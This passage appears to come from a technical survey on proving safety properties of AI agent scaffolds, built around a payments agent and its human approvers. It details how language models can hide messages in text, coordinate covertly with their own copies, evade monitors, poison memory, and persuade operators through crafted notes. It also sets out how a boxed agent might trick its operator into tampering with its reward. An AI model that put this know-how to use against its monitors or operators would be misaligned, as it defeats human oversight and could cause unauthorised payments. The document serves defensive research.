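This solution moves the boundary outward without removing it. An operator who restarts the agent with a slightly different request after each failure also creates a retry loop, and no interpreter can label what the operator has learned.

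### Labels on saved text

Tracking can also end when text is stored. A log file contains only characters, so when a program saves a note on Monday, the note's label is lost unless the program saves it too. A program that opens the log on Tuesday therefore has to choose a label. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes all data sources are inside the program.

LLMbda treats unlabelled values as trusted and public by default, so a tool that omits the label would turn Monday's untrusted note into trusted text. Narisetty and colleagues report the same default in the deployed form of FIDES, another label-based defence. Garby and colleagues' banking agent avoids this problem by marking everything it reads from a file as untrusted. This is safe, but it gives the company's own price list the same label as a stranger's note. A rule that only adds U would also not restore a lost S,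 so a secret could come back from storage without its protection.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) saves the label together with the data. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. The model that plans Tuesday's steps sees a description of what the agent has stored, but not the contents. When the plan runs, the agent retrieves the account number with the label saved on Monday. In tests that spanned several requests, attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time. But the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks need outside data for a sensitive action.

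Labels also become less informative when models rewrite text. If a model summarizes nine trusted notes and one untrusted one, nobody can tell which parts of the summary came from which note. *ClawMMU* (2026) cautiously gives derived text the lowest authority of any of its inputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that combining labels in this way can eventually put every label on every piece of data, which makes the labels useless.

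Stored text also has to remain trustworthy over time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that current defences typically check a memory entry only when the agent writes it, and that a harmful entry is harder to remove once other agents have received it. Restoring an old backup can also bring back an entry that the company had withdrawn. *ClawMMU* addresses this problem. In *MemLineage* (2026), whoever writes an entry signs it. If the keys are safe, the signature can show where the entry came from, but not whether it is true.

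Jiang and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for memory and checked the single-user version in Lean. In PerMIT, the main model cannot read an untrusted entry until a person or another model has confirmed its exact text on a screen. The theorem compares two runs with the same user inputs but different untrusted memories. If the confirmation screens show the same things and receive the same answers, the main model behaves the same way in both runs. Untrusted memory can therefore influence the main model only through what the screen shows. As in the judgement statement, safety depends on the reader, which may now be a model.

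PerMIT's confirmations are also broader than the approvals in P. Once a user has confirmed a value for a tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool at any time. If a user has confirmed a payment of 50 euros to one firm and 9,000 euros to another, PerMIT's guarantee would allow the agent to pay 9,000 euros to the first. P rules this out because it ties payee and amount together.

Labels can also help with the two reviewers. If one reviewer sees only the payment card and the contracts, noninterference can guarantee that the wording of the agent's notes does not affect that reviewer's verdict on a given proposal. This removes one way of misleading both reviewers at once, but they may still share blind spots.

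### From logs to training data

Training removes labels more thoroughly than storage does, because a model's weights do not record which document it learned each thing from. Filtering the training text may not stop one model's traits from passing to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained another copy of the same base model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. A copy trained on numbers from a model that had learned to give harmful answers also became more likely to give harmful answers.

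The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, and putting the numbers in a prompt did not pass on the preference. It is therefore a risk for companies that train on their logs, but not for a model that only reads them. Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) and traced it to a small share of the tokens in the training data. They also found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

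Ordinary, readable transcripts can also end up in training data by accident. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that an early version of the model sometimes treated details from a fictional scenario as real. The company traced this to published transcripts of its earlier experiments, which had entered the training data.

P holds for a retrained payments model just as it did for the old one, but the company needs to remeasure the rate of false proposals. If its reviewers learned from the same logs, it also needs to remeasure their joint miss rate.

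## Can text carry a hidden message, and can its size be limited?

The number sequences that passed on a liking for owls looked ordinary, and nobody had deliberately hidden anything in them. A model could also hide a message on purpose. The choice between two wordings of the note about invoice 41 gives the payments agent one bit, and a log of a thousand such notes gives it a thousand bits. An operator could check every fact in those notes and still miss a message that a later model would pick up from their wording. The company can try to detect such messages, or it can leave the model so few choices that any message has to be short.

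### When nobody can detect the message

Finding hidden messages is a statistical problem. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary note reads *x*, and let *S*(*x*) be the probability that a note with a hidden message does. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, uses relative entropy to measure how far apart the two are, an idea he had first published in 1998:

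*D*(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂(*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)), summed over all notes *x*.

*D* is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case no test on the notes can do better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power.

Suppose ordinary notes about a correct invoice start with the invoice number 90% of the time, while a model hiding messages starts only half its notes that way. *D* is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per note. Cachin's bound implies that a reviewer who never flags an ordinary note will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2⁻ᴰ, which is 69% for a single note. Over 20 independent notes, *D* grows to about 10.6 and the bound falls to about one in 1,600, so a reviewer may notice the difference in frequencies. If the model's notes followed the ordinary frequencies exactly, *D* would be zero, and reading more notes would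 give the reviewer no more evidence.

In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn introduced a computational version in *Provably Secure Steganography*. It requires only that no efficient reviewer can tell the two kinds of note apart, where "efficient" means that the reviewer's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the secret key. For every such reviewer, the difference

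|Pr(flags an ordinary note) − Pr(flags a note with a hidden message)|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the key length. They proved that systems with this property exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on such functions.

A filter that caught every message of this kind could therefore also break the cryptography behind it. Using a stronger language model as the filter does not help, because the model is still an efficient program. Filters can catch carelessly hidden messages, which may be most of them in practice. But a proof about the scaffold must also cover a model that hides its messages well, because the arbitrary-output assumption allows for one.

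To apply either definition, a reviewer must also know what ordinary text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for a language model's reasoning, because collecting ordinary examples requires already knowing which ones contain hidden messages. They propose instead to measure the text's effect on two readers, a receiver that may know the convention and a sentinel, which is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both do the same task with and without the text, and the steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. If a log raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%, the gap is 35 percentage points.

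This method can work even when no test on the text itself would detect a hidden message. But the tester has to choose a task in which the message is useful. For example, a hidden note about a payment next March would not improve anyone's answers today. The sentinel also has to be capable enough, because a weak one makes difficult but innocent text look like a hidden message.

### What the sender and the reader need

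A text can carry a hidden message only if it could have been written differently. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave each of seven models a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a story. The same model then had to pick which of two stories with different secrets went with a given word, a test that guessing would pass half the time. The secret word never appeared in any story, but Llama 4 Maverick matched 79% of its stories correctly, and four of the other six models scored between 64% and 78%.

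With short jokes, the leak disappeared, and accuracy stayed between 46% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a joke that stays the same whatever the word is reveals nothing about it. Stories written under an instruction to avoid everything associated with the word still revealed it, because they moved conspicuously away from it. GPT-5.4 picked the right story only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its guesses would have given the right answer 91.2% of the time.

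These leaks were unintentional, and a reader could pick them up from the usual associations between words, without an agreed code. Opus 4.6 matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories correctly, better than DeepSeek did with its own. A deliberate message usually needs a secret key or a convention for interpreting the text.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reviews what different systems for hiding messages in text require. One perfectly secure system needs a shared random key that is used only once and a reader that can at least partly predict the sender's word probabilities. A copy of the same model is well placed to do this. Computational security requires less. If ordinary text has enough entropy, two models with no previously shared secret can even agree on a secret key through ordinary-looking messages, though neither can then be sure that the other is not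 an impostor.

These results concern a reviewer who only reads the notes. A scaffold can also rewrite them, and none of the systems in the review has a general guarantee that a hidden message will survive deliberate changes. However, rewriting makes the text less useful, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps any message that the meaning carries.

### Copies that have never met

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same arbitrary choices without agreeing on them first. People do this too. Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Picking at random would succeed 1% of the time, but people often do better because numbers such as 1, 50 and 100 stand out. Game theorists call such choices focal points.

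Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored each group by the probability that two randomly chosen members give the same answer. If seven of ten players choose one answer and three choose another, the score is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 53%. The models often matched or beat the human groups, and models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups did. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer could depend on subtle cultural context. Longer reasoning did not help the models, and one sometimes wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

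To share a code, two models must agree on more than a single answer. Four messages can be matched one-to-one with four secrets in 24 ways, and two models that each choose a way at random will agree on average about one message in four. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that new pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed completely on one set of messages but less well on others. When the researchers assigned meanings that conflicted with the pair's expectations, the receiver at first got every one wrong. Copies of a model can therefore share part of a convention in advance, but they need contact to establish an unfamiliar one.

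The pairs did much better after contact. In a simulated security task, one copy knew which of four connections was malicious and had instructions to keep this confidential. A monitor checked its reports before the other copy read them. After 60 rounds, the second copy identified the malicious connection 98.8% of the time (chance is 25%). Without the history of earlier rounds, it was right only 26.2% of the time, but with just the last eight rounds, it was right 95.6% of the time. The end of the payments agent's log could provide a history of about that length.

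The ability varied between models. With Sol as the reader, GPT-5.6 Terra did nearly as well as Sol, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games. The reader performed near chance when GPT-5.6 Luna was the writer, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. Rewriting the reports disrupted an established convention, but all three pairs whose reports were rewritten from the start still learned to communicate. The task rewarded both copies whenever the second one found the connection, which gave them a reason to communicate that ordinary agents may not have.

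### Longer messages

Those pairs only had to pass on one of four values, and longer messages are harder. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) described the abilities of models at the time as rudimentary, although explicit guidance improved them considerably. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) then tested 28 models on a counting task, in which the model answers an everyday question and hides a short sequence of digits in its answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got every digit right in 54% of attempts with both four and eight digits. By chance, a text would contain the right four digits about once in 100,000 attempts. With 16 digits, Opus 4.5 never succeeded, and the highest rate among the leading models was 4%. Karpov also asked five models to solve a maths problem in hidden steps while openly answering something else, and none managed it in 83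 trials.

Such success rates can be too low or too high. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 texts in which one of three models tried to hide a message for another instance of itself. In 168 of them, the message was present but the reader missed it, so a test of the whole exchange would count a successful sender as a failure. They also changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts. Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four, apparently because it corrected what it read to something more plausible. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

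Whether a hidden message gets through depends on the reader as well as the sender. From the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. A company that checks its log with one model therefore learns little about what another could read there. Its checking software may also look for the wrong thing. In one part of the experiment, Gemini recovered 331 of the 400 messages it had hidden, while the researchers' original checking program, which looked for messages in the form the researchers expected, had found none of them.

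In all of these experiments except the stories with secret words, the models were told to hide messages or rewarded for communicating, so the experiments measure ability, not how often a model would do this unprompted. The counting test also predates the current models, and each new version of Claude Opus did better on it than the last.

### Counting the possible messages

The size of a hidden message can be limited without detecting the message. Suppose the scaffold accepts *N* different outputs for a task. A reader who sees only the output can distinguish at most *N* cases, and a message of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so 2ᵇ ≤ *N* and *b* is at most log₂ *N*. This limit holds for any model, any such reader and any convention between them, including conventions that nobody has thought of.

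| What the model can choose | Number of possibilities | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 equally acceptable plans | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A text of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), with two acceptable options for each | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 bits |
| One of two outputs in each of 200 runs | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |
| A note of 500 characters from an alphabet of 100 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 3,322 bits |
| The order of 96 payment proposals | 96! | about 498 bits |

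The order of the proposals is easy to overlook because it is not text. The scaffold can remove the choice of order by collecting the day's proposals and showing them sorted by invoice number, but suppliers then wait until evening for their money.

If a model uses some outputs more often than others, it conveys on average at most the entropy of its choice, which may be far below log₂ *N* bits. A model that picks the same one of 1,024 plans 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others conveys at most about 0.18 bits per plan instead of 10. But this lower limit depends on how often the model picks each plan. An arbitrary model may use all the plans equally, so a proof that covers every model can rely only on the number of plans the program accepts.

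### One correct answer

In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks a powerful model's outputs before they take effect. Nora Ammann, who advocates this approach, proposes a very strict limit as a defence against steganography. The model must supply an answer with proofs that it is correct and that no other answer is. The user receives the answer if the verifier accepts the proofs, and only a refusal otherwise. Each question therefore has two possible outcomes, so the model controls at most one bit.

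Let Correct(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is a correct answer to question *x*. Uniqueness means that if Correct(*x*, *y*) and Correct(*x*, *y′*) both hold, then *y* = *y′*. So an honest model and a hostile one must return the same answer if both pass the verifier. This guarantee covers the content of the output as well as the program's actions, and it holds for any model. The question must come from someone trustworthy, because a model that could choose the question could also choose the answer.

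When it is too hard to prove that a solution is unique, Ammann suggests an upper limit on the entropy of the choice between solutions. For an arbitrary model, this limit again comes from counting the possible outcomes. If a proof shows that a question has at most eight correct answers, there are at most nine outcomes including a refusal, so the model can convey at most about 3.2 bits.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to limit the answers of an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, without requiring a proof that any answer is correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one thing it could write would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle may therefore only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. For example, it might name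 the company on a stock exchange whose shares will do best next week.

Such a list would also make the reader assumption K much easier to test. If the payments agent could attach only one of 32 fixed sentences to a proposal, each note would carry at most five bits, and the company could try all 32 on its operators. With free text, it would have to consider 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible notes. The tests would still give only an estimated error rate for each sentence. They would reveal little about the effect of several notes read together, because a screen with the last ten notes could show 32¹⁰ (about 10¹⁵) different sequences.

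### Choices that remain

The limit of one bit holds only if the model has no other choice that a reader can observe. Correct answers can differ in form. A model can factor 15 as 3 × 5 or 5 × 3, and a number with ten different prime factors allows 10! orders, so the choice of order can carry almost 22 bits. The specification must therefore allow only one form, such as ascending order with fixed spacing. Trusted code can enforce this by parsing the answer and printing it again in that form.

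The proofs must also stay hidden from readers. A theorem has many proofs, and a long one gives the model far more room to hide a message than the answer does. The verifier can check a proof and then delete it, since it only has to report whether the proof is valid. But an engineer who opens a rejected proof to find the mistake becomes a reader, and so does a model that later trains on stored proofs. The same applies to explanations, but withholding them deprives people of useful information. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were more accurate than those who worked alone.

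A model may also be able to control when its answer arrives. If a reader can see the second within an hour at which the answer appeared, the model can choose any of 3,600 times or refuse, which raises the limit from one bit to almost 12. The scaffold can prevent this by releasing every result at the end of the hour, but a proof like Moon and Varshney's would not show that it does, because their formal model leaves out timing. Refusals also need a fixed wording, because a model that can choose among 15 reasons for refusing has 16 possible outputs, including the answer, and these can carry four bits.

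Each further question adds one bit, so 200 questions allow 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of ordinary computer text. The retry loop around CaMeL had the same weakness. A scaffold can count questions and stop at a fixed number, and a proof can cover that rule.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. In their example, people trust messages of up to five bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Two oracles that each supply half of the answer could together deliver a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this arrangement only if someone can verify the first half before asking for the second, and if each oracle cares only about its reward for the current answer.

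A proof for an arbitrary model cannot use that requirement, because the proof assumes nothing about the model's goals. It has to treat two five-bit answers as one ten-bit answer, and someone has to judge all 1,024 combinations safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, depends even more on the system's goals. It may write answers of any length, but it receives a reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic system scores the answer and nobody reads it. A system whose only goal is this reward gains nothing by manipulating its readers, but an arbitrary model might manipulate them anyway.

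The most serious restriction is that few useful tasks have a single correct answer. Totals do, but trusted code can usually calculate those without a model. Summaries, emails and plans have an enormous number of acceptable versions. Ammann does not consider her approach promising for chatbots. A specification can create a unique answer by requiring the cheapest plan and breaking ties alphabetically, but the model then has to prove that no cheaper plan exists. For many scheduling problems, a program can quickly check that a plan works, but all known methods for ruling out every cheaper plan can take exponentially long.

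### Few bits can do a lot of damage

Even one bit can decide a payment. If an operator approves a proposal when the note says "urgent" and rejects it otherwise, that word determines whether the company pays 9,000 euros. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle could have a similar effect by giving one name from its list, because investors who read its prediction may buy the shares and make it come true. They therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it.

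Schroeder de Witt makes the general argument using the confinement problem, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which then sends its owner a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. If the customer cannot remove this channel, Lampson advises reducing its capacity. The owner can then learn no more than the capacity per bill multiplied by the number of bills.

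Schroeder de Witt accepts this limit on information but denies that it limits harm. An ordinary program does not favor the most damaging fact over the rest of the record, but a model that understands the data may use its only bit to report whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The sender and recipient may not have to agree on this beforehand if it is obvious to both which fact matters most.

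A small leak implies little harm if the sender is not strategic, or if the two sides have no shared sense of which fact to send. But a proof for arbitrary models cannot assume either condition. A small leak also implies little harm if the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains. But a yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit, so to rely on this, the company would have to close the channel almost completely.

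It can be easier to limit the consequences directly. With P's limit of 10,000 euros per payment and a limit of 96 proposals a day, the program can send at most 960,000 euros a day, however many bits the notes carry. A company that cannot afford to lose that much can lower either limit.

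## Can the human reader be included in the formal model?

The scaffold enforces the daily maximum of 960,000 euros no matter what the operator clicks. To prove more than such limits, an author has to include assumptions about the operator's behaviour in the formal model. Let *H* be the set of behaviours that the model allows the operator. A proof of the world requirement R then needs *H* to be safe, meaning that every behaviour in *H* leads only to payments the company owes, and sound, meaning that *H* contains the real operator's behaviour. Specialists call a sound set an over-approximation, because it may contain many behaviours that no real operator would show. Making *H* larger makes it more likely to be sound but less likely to be safe.

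### An operator who may do anything

The largest possible *H* contains every behaviour, and the proof of P already makes this assumption about clicks. An operator who may click anything may also click whatever the model requests in its notes, so the only payment limits guaranteed under this assumption are those that would hold even if the company gave the model the approve button.

Such limits can still be useful. The scaffold could discard any proposal for a payee outside a register of 40 suppliers, or any proposal that would take the month's total above 300,000 euros. For the second check, it keeps a running total that resets to zero each month. It adds a payment only after the proposal has passed the check, so by induction the total never exceeds 300,000 euros. With the register in place, a hostile model and a careless operator can at worst pay a genuine supplier too much, and the company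 may be able to get that money back.

A second approver does not strengthen a proof of this kind, because the second person may also approve everything. In practice a second person may well catch mistakes, but the proof can include that benefit only by assuming something about how people behave.

Real operators can also do more than press two buttons. Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, define an "untrained human" who may send anything they know to anyone and accept anything that anyone sends. No protocol can keep this person's password secret, because an attacker can ask for it. An untrained operator who knows the company's bank login could give it away or make a transfer by hand, and the scaffold's limits would not apply. To extend the limits to all of the company's money, the company must keep bank credentials from the operator or have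 the bank enforce the same limits. It must also stop the operator from adding names to the register.

### From protocols to ceremonies

At the opposite extreme, the usual tools for checking security protocols let attackers do anything in their power but assume that everyone else, including human users, follows the specification exactly. *X Men*, a paper on a tool for modelling human mistakes, calls this a "black&white" view. Under this assumption, *H* contains only the prescribed behaviour, which real people may not follow.

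In 2007 Carl Ellison proposed widening the idea of a protocol, which consists of the messages that machines exchange, to that of a ceremony. According to IRISA's *Modélisation de cérémonies de sécurité*, a project description from a French computing laboratory, a ceremony also includes the users, the physical equipment, any objects or legal rights that change hands, and influences such as stress and fatigue. A typical example is an online bank transfer, in which a person logs in, fills in the details and checks a code sent by text message. *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* (Bella and Coles-Kemp, 2012) defines a ceremony as a protocol plus everything out of band, meaning everything that happens outside the protocol's own messages. For the payments agent, this includes the folder of contracts, a phone call to a supplier and a conversation with a colleague.

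Researchers first modelled ceremonies in many separate ways. *Nothing is Out-of-Band* (Fila and Radomirović, 2024) offers a single formalism for ceremonies and protocols. According to IRISA, its two main elements are a relation of possession, which records what each person, machine or document has, knows or contains, and a set of transformations, which change those possessions as the ceremony proceeds. In the payments example, the log contains a note, and reading the log is a transformation after which the operator knows the note. The formalism can therefore represent what the operator has read, wherever they read it. Whoever writes the formal model still has to specify what an operator who knows the note may do next.

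### A careless bank customer

Basin and colleagues analysed a ceremony in which a customer orders a bank transfer on a computer that an attacker may control. The customer also has a trusted device, which shares a secret key with the bank after an earlier login. The ceremony has six steps:

1. The customer enters the transfer on the computer.
2. The computer passes the transfer to the bank.
3. The bank encrypts the transfer together with a fresh random number and sends the result through the computer to the device.
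4. The device decrypts the transfer and displays it.
5. The customer presses OK.
6. The device computes a confirmation from the transfer and the random number, encrypts it and sends it through the computer to the bank.

Basin and colleagues used the protocol verifier Tamarin to prove that the bank accepts a transfer only if the customer sent it, provided the customer follows every step. For an untrained customer, Tamarin found an attack in which the computer sends the bank the attacker's transfer, the device displays it correctly, and the customer presses OK without reading it.

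Basin and colleagues then replaced the OK button with a fresh code that the device displays beside the transfer and the customer has to type in. This protects a customer who knows none of the steps but follows one rule, which is to compare every transfer they read with the one they wrote down beforehand. An untrained customer is still unprotected, because they can copy the code and ignore the transfer.

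The same rule does not help with the OK button, because it applies only to what the customer reads, and a customer can press OK without reading anything. With the code, the customer has to read the display to know what to type.

| How the customer confirms the transfer | Customer follows every step | Customer follows only the comparison rule | Customer may do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses OK | Proved | Attack found | Attack found |
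| Types the code shown beside the transfer | Proved | Proved | Attack found |
| Enters the transfer on the trusted device, which signs it | Proved | Proved | Proved |

The bottom row describes an extended version of Phoolproof, the only one of the six phone-based protocols compared that could authenticate a transfer from an untrained customer. But the proof shows only that the customer sent the transfer, which is still true if a fraudster talked the customer into it over the phone. In the version with the code, Basin and colleagues likewise assume that the customer's written notes reflect what the customer intends.

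### The same ceremony for the payments agent

The bank customer knows which transfer they want, but the payments operator learns of each payment from the model. The operator therefore needs something to check the payment against, such as a list of debts that someone else compiled from contracts and delivery notes and that the agent cannot change. The approval card shows the payee, account, amount and a fresh code, and the operator's rule is to type the code only if the payment is on the list.

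With this rule, R has a short proof. If the program sends a payment *p*, the operator typed the code for *p*, and could only have learned that code from the card for *p*. By the rule, the payment shown on the card was on the list. The card is faithful, so that payment is *p*. If the list contains only real debts, the company owes *p*.

The claim that the operator can learn the code only from the card needs qualifying, because a note could contain a guess, such as "type 4821 to release the delivery". If the scaffold picks a random four-digit code after the model has finished writing, the guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. At 96 proposals a day, an operator who always typed the guess would approve a payment this way about once every 104 working days on average. With a six-digit code, this would happen about once every 40 years.

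The comparison rule that Basin and colleagues formalize also needs a change, because it compares each message with what the person knew at the start and never updates that knowledge. If the model proposes the same invoice twice, both proposals match the person's list of debts, and the company pays twice. To prevent this, someone has to cross each debt off the list after payment.

The proof replaces K with a rule that the company can teach and audit. But it still assumes that the operator will follow the rule whatever they have read, which is a claim about every possible text. The operator could read a note saying that the list is out of date and that the finance department has confirmed this payment. If the operator believes the note, they will break the rule and the proof will not apply.

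A person may not need to make the comparison at all. If the list is a computer file, the scaffold can check each proposal against it and cross off paid debts. R then holds even if the operator approves everything, provided the list is right. The operator's judgement matters for compiling the list and for deciding on payments that are not on it yet, and nobody has an equally simple rule for those tasks. Rules that are easy to formalize therefore tend to cover the part of the job that least needs a person.

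### Slips and misunderstandings

Another way to build *H* is to start from the correct behaviour and add mistakes. Quamara and Viganò (2025), in *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, use four kinds: a person may skip an action, add one, replace one piece of information with another of the same type, or act in the wrong order. Their software generates the altered ceremonies, with matching changes to the other participants' responses, and Tamarin checks them for violations. For the payments operator, skipping could mean approving without opening the contract, and replacing could mean opening another firm's contract.

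This method also covers some persuasion. The verifier allows for the operator skipping a check at any point, for any reason. A property that holds despite the skipped check therefore also holds when the operator skips it because of a persuasive note. However, a note may lead the operator to do something that is not among the mistakes in the formal model.

*Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann, 2022) examines which combinations of four human threats leave a ceremony's security properties intact. Four threats give at most 16 combinations, few enough to check each one. A company could use such an analysis to decide which mistakes its training should address first.

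Quamara and Viganò's test case is a reception kiosk designed for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, where an avatar talks to visitors using a language-model chatbot. In the formal model, the kiosk has only five events: it starts, receives a booking code, emails a link, receives a confirmation and sends an access code. The model includes the visitor as a participant who can make mistakes, but it leaves out the avatar's conversation. The analysis also assumes that the kiosk works as specified.

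Basin and colleagues describe two examples of related research that verifies the interface between a person and a machine instead of a protocol. Rukšėnas and colleagues look for errors caused by an interface's design, using a formal model that includes how the user interprets what the system shows. Beckert and Beuster start from GOMS, a psychological model that breaks a task into goals and the steps for reaching them, and add the user's assumptions about the program. Their modeled user can therefore misinterpret the program's state, just as an operator might think a proposal is for one building firm when it is for the other. Both approaches handle a fixed number of participants, whereas Basin and colleagues allow any number of untrained people.

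Basin and colleagues model two kinds of people, experts who occasionally slip and novices who always follow a few rules, and acknowledge that most people fit neither description. Combining the two would be more realistic, but it would add so many possible behaviours that verification would become much harder.

### A screen without the model's words

The company can also leave the operator's behaviour open and restrict what they see. If the decision screen shows only what trusted code prints, and the operator reads nothing else, their answer depends on the card *s* alone. The judgement statement from the earlier division of K then becomes:

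For every card *s*, if *g*(*s*) = approve, then the company owes *R*(*s*).

Removing the box with the model's explanation isn't enough, because the model also chooses the payee's name. It could propose a payment to "Already Approved By Finance Ltd". In a stricter design, the model returns a supplier's number, and the scaffold prints the name and account from the company's register. With 40 suppliers and amounts in cents up to 10,000 euros, there are 40 million possible cards, compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible notes. One card can therefore carry at most about 25 bits, by the counting argument used for hidden messages.

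The scaffold's author can prove, as with the card alone, that the notes do not affect what the screen shows for a given series of proposals. But the model still chooses the proposals and their order, so it can show the operator forty correct cards before a false one. Strictly speaking, *g* therefore also depends on the earlier cards.

Testing also becomes more informative. No company can try 40 million cards on its operators, but false cards fall into a few kinds, such as the wrong supplier, the wrong amount, goods that never arrived and invoices already paid. The company can test dozens of each. A hostile model may still find the two suppliers that operators confuse most easily, but it cannot add an argument for paying the wrong one.

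If the card shows only a payee and an amount, the operator loses explanations that would help when the model is honest. Suppose a supplier bills 8,400 euros on an order for 9,000 because the company returned a pallet. The payment looks wrong without that explanation, so the operator has to search for the reason or reject a payment the company owes.

As a compromise, the model could point to documents without describing them. `Propose` would then include an order number, and trusted code would display the order, the delivery note and the returns slip from the company's records. The scaffold should show everything filed under the order number, because a model that could select individual documents could show an order and leave out its cancellation. Some of these documents contain text from suppliers, who may have reasons to mislead the operator. Some explanations have no supporting document,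 for example when a supplier has agreed to a discount by phone. The operator then has to call the supplier or trust the model's explanation.

The restriction also fails if the operator reads the log somewhere else. An operator who read Monday's notes earlier remembers them at the decision screen, so their answer depends on *t* again. The proof about the screen remains correct, but K can fail.

In the formal model of Basin et al., everything a person receives through any channel goes into a single store of knowledge. One of the model's rules, NoGet, makes the person reject every message with a certain tag, and a modeler could use it to state that the operator never accepts the agent's notes. But because the rule depends on the tag, it doesn't block a note that a colleague repeats in an email, which arrives as the colleague's message. The company can block the operator's access to the log and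 let someone without approval rights read it, but it can hardly stop the two from talking.

### An operator sealed in with the agent

A much more drastic design seals the operator in a room with the computer that runs the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent of this kind, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent prints a text, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens by giving a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its texts to maximize the total reward of the current episode only.

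The safety argument depends on this goal. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and BoMAI considers a text that would make the operator send money somewhere after leaving the room. All ten rewards are fixed by the time the money moves, so the plan adds nothing to the total. If the text makes the operator leave early, BoMAI loses the remaining rewards. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room. The argument holds even if BoMAI knows that the outside world exists. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, accepts that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer this without observing that world.

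Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it might conclude that its reward is a number in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number. To prevent this, BoMAI gives less initial weight to explanations of the world that need more memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies the weight by a factor β below 1. With β = ½, an explanation that needs ten more cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight.

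Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate explanation linking the rewards to the agent's effects on the outside world needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually and permanently abandons all such explanations with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not show how many episodes this takes, and they offer only informal reasons to expect safety before then. BoMAI also needs far more computation than any computer can provide.

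None of this applies to an arbitrary model, which may print a text that leads the operator to go to the bank after the episode even though the model gains no reward from it. BoMAI is only indifferent to the outside world, so if two texts earn the same expected reward and one of them causes harm after the door opens, its choice between them is arbitrary.

For any model, a perfectly sealed room guarantees only that no information leaves while the door is closed. The payments operator could not send a payment from inside, so they would have to send it after leaving, while still remembering the notes. R would then depend on the same reader assumption as before.

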